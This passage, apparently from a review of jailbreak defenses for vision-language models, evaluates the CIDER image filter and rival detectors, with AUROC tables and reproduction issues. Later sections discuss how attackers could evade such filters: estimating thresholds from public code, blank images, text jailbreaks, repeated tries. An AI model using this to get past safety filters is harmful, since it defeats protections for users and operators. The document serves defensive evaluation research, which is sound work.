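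DiffCAP and CIDER also impair different uses of the model. On clean images, DiffCAP lowered LLaVA's accuracy on general questions from 74.5% to 70.3%. Small letters smear easily, and accuracy on questions about text in the picture fell further, from 37.1% to 28.3%, a loss of nearly a quarter. CIDER had little effect on reading text but reduced recognition accuracy, so it might suit a service that mostly handles receipts and screenshots better than DiffCAP would.

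In *CODEFEND*, Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this damage by training the cleaner on pairs of adversarial and clean versions of the same image, so that it learns what to remove. They also used a language model to add a protective prefix to the user's question. On clean images, caption quality fell by 4% to 6%, compared with 10% to 17% for DiffPure. They tested the method against attacks that made models misdescribe images or answer questions about them wrongly, so the results don't show how well it would stop a jailbreak.

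## Later tests, and attackers who know the filter

### Optimized images

Xu and colleagues designed CIDER for optimized images, but only one independent team appears to have tested it on them. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, compared it with four other published detectors and a new one of their own. (This Xu is Zhihao Xu, not CIDER's Yue Xu.)

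The team tested five attacks. They applied four of them to 400 requests from MM-SafetyBench, a standard collection of harmful requests with images, and took the fifth, HADES, from its own dataset. For harmless inputs, they used 400 questions from SEED-Bench, a general test of image understanding, and then 400 from a newer version of MM-Vet. Two of the attacks, Qi and colleagues' attack and UMK, optimize pixels. UMK also optimizes text placed before the request.

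They report AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless input. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a badly chosen one can't lower it.

| CIDER's AUROC | Qi et al. attack, SEED-Bench | Qi et al. attack, MM-Vet v2 | UMK, SEED-Bench | UMK, MM-Vet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
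| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| CogVLM | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

CIDER ranked attacks clearly above harmless inputs only for Qi and colleagues' attack on Qwen2.5-VL. In most other cases, it did worse than guessing. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless SEED-Bench questions, CIDER caught 4.3% of the inputs from that attack on Qwen2.5-VL, 0.5% of those from UMK on the same model, and none of the attacks on the other two models.

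These results are hard to reconcile with the original paper, which reports 80% detection at a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean images. Those rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. If CIDER flags about 30% of ordinary questions, as its MM-Vet scores suggest, the minimum falls to 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. The choice of harmless inputs could therefore explain much of the gap, but not an AUROC as low as 0.35. The attacks must also have produced smaller similarity drops than those in the original test.

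One possible reason is that Qi and colleagues' method produces images that work with many requests, so the 400 attack inputs for each model may use very few different images. An image that happens to produce a small drop would then spoil the whole result. A sign error in the scoring is less likely, because reversing the scores would turn 0.35 into 0.65 but also turn the good result on Qwen2.5-VL into 0.16.

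Liang and colleagues give only two settings for CIDER, one of them the diffusion denoiser, so another team would struggle to find the cause. They did confirm its speed, at 0.75 to 1.38 seconds per input. *MMJ-Bench* also tested CIDER, but the test was not independent because two of CIDER's authors worked on the benchmark.

Detecting these images may not require the user's text. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, computed 51 statistics from each image, such as how much of its detail lies in fine patterns and how sharply its brightness changes, and gave them to a small classifier. They used 500 ImageNet photographs and 500 adversarial counterparts at each of four attack strengths, and held back a fifth of the images for testing. Accuracy rose from 86.8% for the faintest changes to 98.2% when the attacker could alter the pixels without limit, and AUROC rose from 0.930 to 0.987.

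The team didn't run CIDER on the same images, so these figures don't show which method is better. FeatureLens must be trained on labeled adversarial images, while CIDER needs only clean images to set its threshold. The harmless images were all ImageNet photographs, so the false positive rate on screenshots or drawings could be quite different.

### Typographic and mixed attacks

Typographic attacks and attacks that combine text with generated pictures are outside CIDER's stated scope. A low score on them doesn't contradict the paper's claims, but it matters to operators, who can't choose which attacks they face.

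Two teams tested CIDER on such attacks with nearly the same models and datasets. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, in their June 2026 paper, both used LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen-VL, with attacks from MM-SafetyBench and FigStep and harmless inputs from MM-Vet.

| CIDER's AUROC | Jiang et al. | Zhang, Zhao et al. |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench, LLaVA-1.6 | 0.850 | 0.673 |
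| MM-SafetyBench, Qwen-VL | 0.764 | 0.673 |
| FigStep images, LLaVA-1.6 | 0.713 | 0.685 |
| FigStep images, Qwen-VL | 0.650 | 0.685 |
| JailbreakV-28K, both models | not tested | 0.607 |

The lower figures are probably more reliable. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built on the released code, and their scores are the same for both models, as they should be if CIDER always uses the same encoder. Jiang and colleagues' scores change with the model even though the text and images stay the same. Their paper also lists AUROCs for CIDER on two sets of text-only prompts, 0.652 and 0.786 with LLaVA, but doesn't explain what image CIDER denoised.

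A detector with an AUROC near 0.67 can still catch almost no attacks at a usable threshold. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of ordinary harmless inputs, then tested the detectors on harmless requests that look harmful, alongside attacks from MM-SafetyBench. CIDER flagged 12.4% of the harmless requests, which seems good compared with the 14.7% to 44.5% flagged by the other five existing detectors on LLaVA.

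But only 12.9% of CIDER's flags were correct. If the test had equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests, as the team's other tests did, CIDER caught only about 1.8% of the attacks:

0.018 / (0.018 + 0.124) ≈ 12.9%

A filter that rarely flags anything will raise fewer false alarms than most. CIDER also doesn't check whether a request is harmful, so the rise from 5% to 12.4% may come more from the pictures than from alarming words.

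Liang and colleagues' results on other attacks also suggest that CIDER's performance depends heavily on the type of image. Its AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.25 on MML, which disguises text inside an image, and between 0.74 and 0.76 on JOOD, which transforms inputs into forms unlike the model's training data. Although JOOD is outside CIDER's scope, the AUROC was higher on it than on most of the optimized images CIDER was designed to catch.

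### Reproducing CIDER

Zhang, Wang and colleagues report the weakest result. They tested CIDER on six ways of putting a request into an image as text, and the July 2026 supplement to their paper gives an AUROC of 0.515. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless inputs, their version caught 1.0% of the attacks. To catch half the attacks, it had to block half the harmless inputs.

This was the implementation that used the wrong CLIP embedding space, so the team don't treat the result as evidence about the published method. They say a faithful version might separate attacks better. They also couldn't obtain the weights for the diffusion denoiser, so they used DnCNN, a denoising network that CIDER's code also supports. DnCNN cleans each image once, so there was one checkpoint instead of seven.

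A correct version of CIDER might not do much better on these attacks, because the text next to each picture was a harmless placeholder. CIDER would measure how well the picture matches a sentence that contains none of the harmful request.

The episode shows how easily an error in a reproduction can go unnoticed, since the faulty version ran normally and produced believable scores. Anyone rebuilding CIDER could first check their version by repeating the pilot experiment, pairing the same requests with adversarial images and clean photographs. If similarity doesn't drop more for the adversarial images than for the photographs, the version's results on other attacks will be weak evidence about CIDER.

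### When the attacker knows the defense

All of these tests used attacks designed without CIDER in mind. Xu and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, which are designed to take the defense into account. Nobody else appears to have published one against CIDER, so its resistance to them is unknown.

An attacker who knows how CIDER works could probably evade it. The method and code are public, so an attacker can run an encoder and a denoiser privately to see roughly how the filter would score an image. The exact threshold may be secret, but it depends on clean images, so an attacker can estimate it. An adversarial image can still show some drop in similarity, as long as the drop stays below the threshold, as it does for 95% of clean calibration images. Since an image can vary in many ways, some images may well pass the filter and still jailbreak the model.

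Detectors for adversarial images have a poor record against attackers who know how they work. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods with attacks tailored to them. Yang and colleagues cite this result as evidence that detectors depended heavily on heuristic assumptions.

Florian Tramèr gave a theoretical reason for caution in 2022. Suppose that for every change to an image up to size ε, a classifier and its detector either reject the changed image or label it correctly. With unlimited computing, one can turn them into a classifier that needs no detector and labels images correctly despite any change up to ε/2. Given a changed image, the new classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for an image the detector accepts, and uses the original classifier's label for that image. The search always succeeds because the clean image is within that range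 and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε of the clean image, so its label must be correct.

Robust classifiers have proved very hard to build, so claims of a robust detector deserve similar skepticism. But Tramèr's argument is about labels, not jailbreaks, and doesn't prove that anyone can evade CIDER.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They attacked four detectors for text-only models, with full access to both the model and the detector. Each detector's threshold was meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. MTK, in the last row, is the team's own detector.

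| Detection rate (%) | Ordinary attack, Llama 2 | Adaptive attack, Llama 2 | Adaptive attack, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83 | 4 | 0 |
| SaP | 73 | 0 | 0 |
| GradSafe | 71 | 12 | 0 |
| HSF | 38 | 28 | 0 |
| MTK | 95 | 76 | 85 |

Three of the four detectors lost most of their ability to detect attacks on Llama 2, and all four lost all of it on Vicuna. On average, 60% of the adaptive attacks on Llama 2 and 88% of those on Vicuna escaped detection and produced a harmful answer. For MTK the figures were 17% and 13%, but MTK's designers built the attacks on it, and someone else might find stronger ones.

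These detectors all rely on the model's internal signals, and CIDER does not, so their figures can't be used to predict how far CIDER's detection rate would fall. But for CIDER too, a high detection rate against ordinary attacks gives little assurance about adaptive ones.

### Reasons CIDER might hold up

One argument for CIDER is that attacking it takes a lot of computation. A diffusion model runs a large network many times, and an attacker who wants to calculate how each pixel affects the final score has to work back through all of those runs. Any randomness in the denoising makes the calculation noisier. But an attacker may need to do this only once, because a single optimized image can work for many requests. The computation required would deter casual attackers more than determined ones.

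Another argument is that the attacker has to both jailbreak the model and evade the filter, and these goals may conflict. Other defenses provide some evidence for this. As Zhang, Zhao and colleagues put more weight on evading MTK, the jailbreak rate of one version of their attack fell from 75% to zero.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a similar conflict when they attacked their own defense, which restates each request in plain language before a safety classifier checks it. Their attacker rewrote a request after each refusal, for up to eight rounds. The system eventually answered 94% of the requests, but only 31% to 38% of them produced a harmful answer, depending on the run. For example, the attacker turned a request to justify a wartime atrocity into one for a balanced article on the origins of the Korean War.

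Attackers may not face the same conflict with CIDER. It doesn't judge the request, so an attacker can leave the harmful wording unchanged and alter only the image. Whether a conflict remains depends on how adversarial images work. If they jailbreak a model by carrying harmful meaning that denoising removes, as Xu and colleagues propose, an image with a small drop in similarity should also be a weak attack. But in their MiniGPT-4 results on RedTeam-2k, the pairs CIDER missed succeeded more often than average, which suggests otherwise.

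### Avoiding the filter altogether

An attacker may not have to outwit CIDER at all. *MMJ-Bench* measured how often six open models gave harmful answers to HarmBench requests with different images, using two automated judges:

| Average attack success rate (%) | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 29.2 | 22.6 |
| Blank image | 44.5 | 39.9 |
| Qi et al. attack, three strengths | 39.5–44.1 | 36.5–39.8 |
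| ImgJP | 46.1 | 42.1 |

On average, a blank image worked about as well as an optimized one. On LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a blank image succeeded 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 60% for adversarial images in CIDER's main test. A blank image has no noise to remove, so CIDER should normally let it through. For models this permissive, blocking adversarial images may barely reduce the harmful output a determined user can get, even if the filter catches all of them.

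Attackers can also bypass CIDER with text jailbreaks. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* tested three, which succeeded 52% to 58% of the time without a defense and 45% to 54% with CIDER. Refusing about one request in ten at random would have lowered the success rates by a similar amount.

Repeated attempts also help the attacker. CIDER missed about 20% of the pairs in its main test. If it missed each new image independently at that rate, the chance that at least one of five would pass is 1 − 0.797⁵, or about 68%. An operator could restrict users who receive several refusals, but given CIDER's false positive rate, this would also restrict many ordinary users.

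### Detectors that read the model's internal states

CIDER examines an image without measuring how the protected model reacts to it. Several newer detectors instead monitor the model as it processes a request, before it writes an answer.

HiddenDetect looks for early signs of a refusal. At each layer, it converts the model's internal state into scores for words and measures how strongly those scores favor terms such as "sorry" and "illegal". Jiang and colleagues found that jailbreaks weaken and delay this signal, so HiddenDetect uses the middle layers, where the signal is clearest.

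Liang and colleagues train a small classifier for each layer to estimate how likely the model is to treat the input as unsafe. A second network learns the usual pattern of these estimates for harmless inputs and flags departures from it. Neither part needs examples of attacks, and training takes seconds. MTK stores examples of harmless and harmful requests, and at each layer measures how close a new input is to the harmless examples relative to the harmful ones. Jailbreaks tend to start near the harmful examples and move toward the harmless ones in later layers.

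In their designers' tests, all three detected attacks much better than CIDER. Liang and colleagues' detector reached an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on every attack when the harmless inputs came from SEED-Bench, and took 0.25 to 0.62 seconds. With harmless inputs from MM-Vet v2, its average AUROC fell to between 0.968 and 0.982. The harmless and harmful inputs came from different collections, so the detector may have achieved its near-perfect result partly by recognizing SEED-Bench questions rather than attacks.

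HiddenDetect also scored lower when other researchers tested it. Its designers reported an AUROC of 0.910 for Qwen-VL on MM-SafetyBench, while Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured 0.774. It was one of the detectors that failed almost completely under adaptive attack. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation can't account for attacks that manipulate internal representations.

All three detectors need access to the model's internal states. A company that runs an open model has this access, as does the developer of a closed one. A company that rents a closed model usually doesn't, but it can still use CIDER.

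FlowGuard, presented at ICML 2026, needs less access. Like CIDER, it checks whether text and image fit together, but it does so by comparing what the protected model predicts from the text alone, from the image alone, and from both. These predictions tend to be compatible for harmless inputs, and attacks disrupt that compatibility. FlowGuard learns what is normal from harmless inputs only.

*Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* introduced FlowGuard and reports an overall AUROC of 0.942 for it, with a loss of less than 3% on ordinary tasks. No attack in the main test succeeded against FlowGuard more than 14.2% of the time. Llama Guard 4, a separate safety classifier, did better on the three text jailbreaks, which succeeded 5.8% to 8.5% of the time against it and 9.1% to 14.2% of the time against FlowGuard.

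FlowGuard also worked on the closed model GPT-4.1-mini, using only the probabilities of the most likely next words. Attacks succeeded 10.4% of the time on average. A company renting a model could therefore use FlowGuard if the provider discloses those probabilities. Because the predictions come from the protected model, FlowGuard could detect an image that affects that model but has little effect on the separate encoder CIDER uses.
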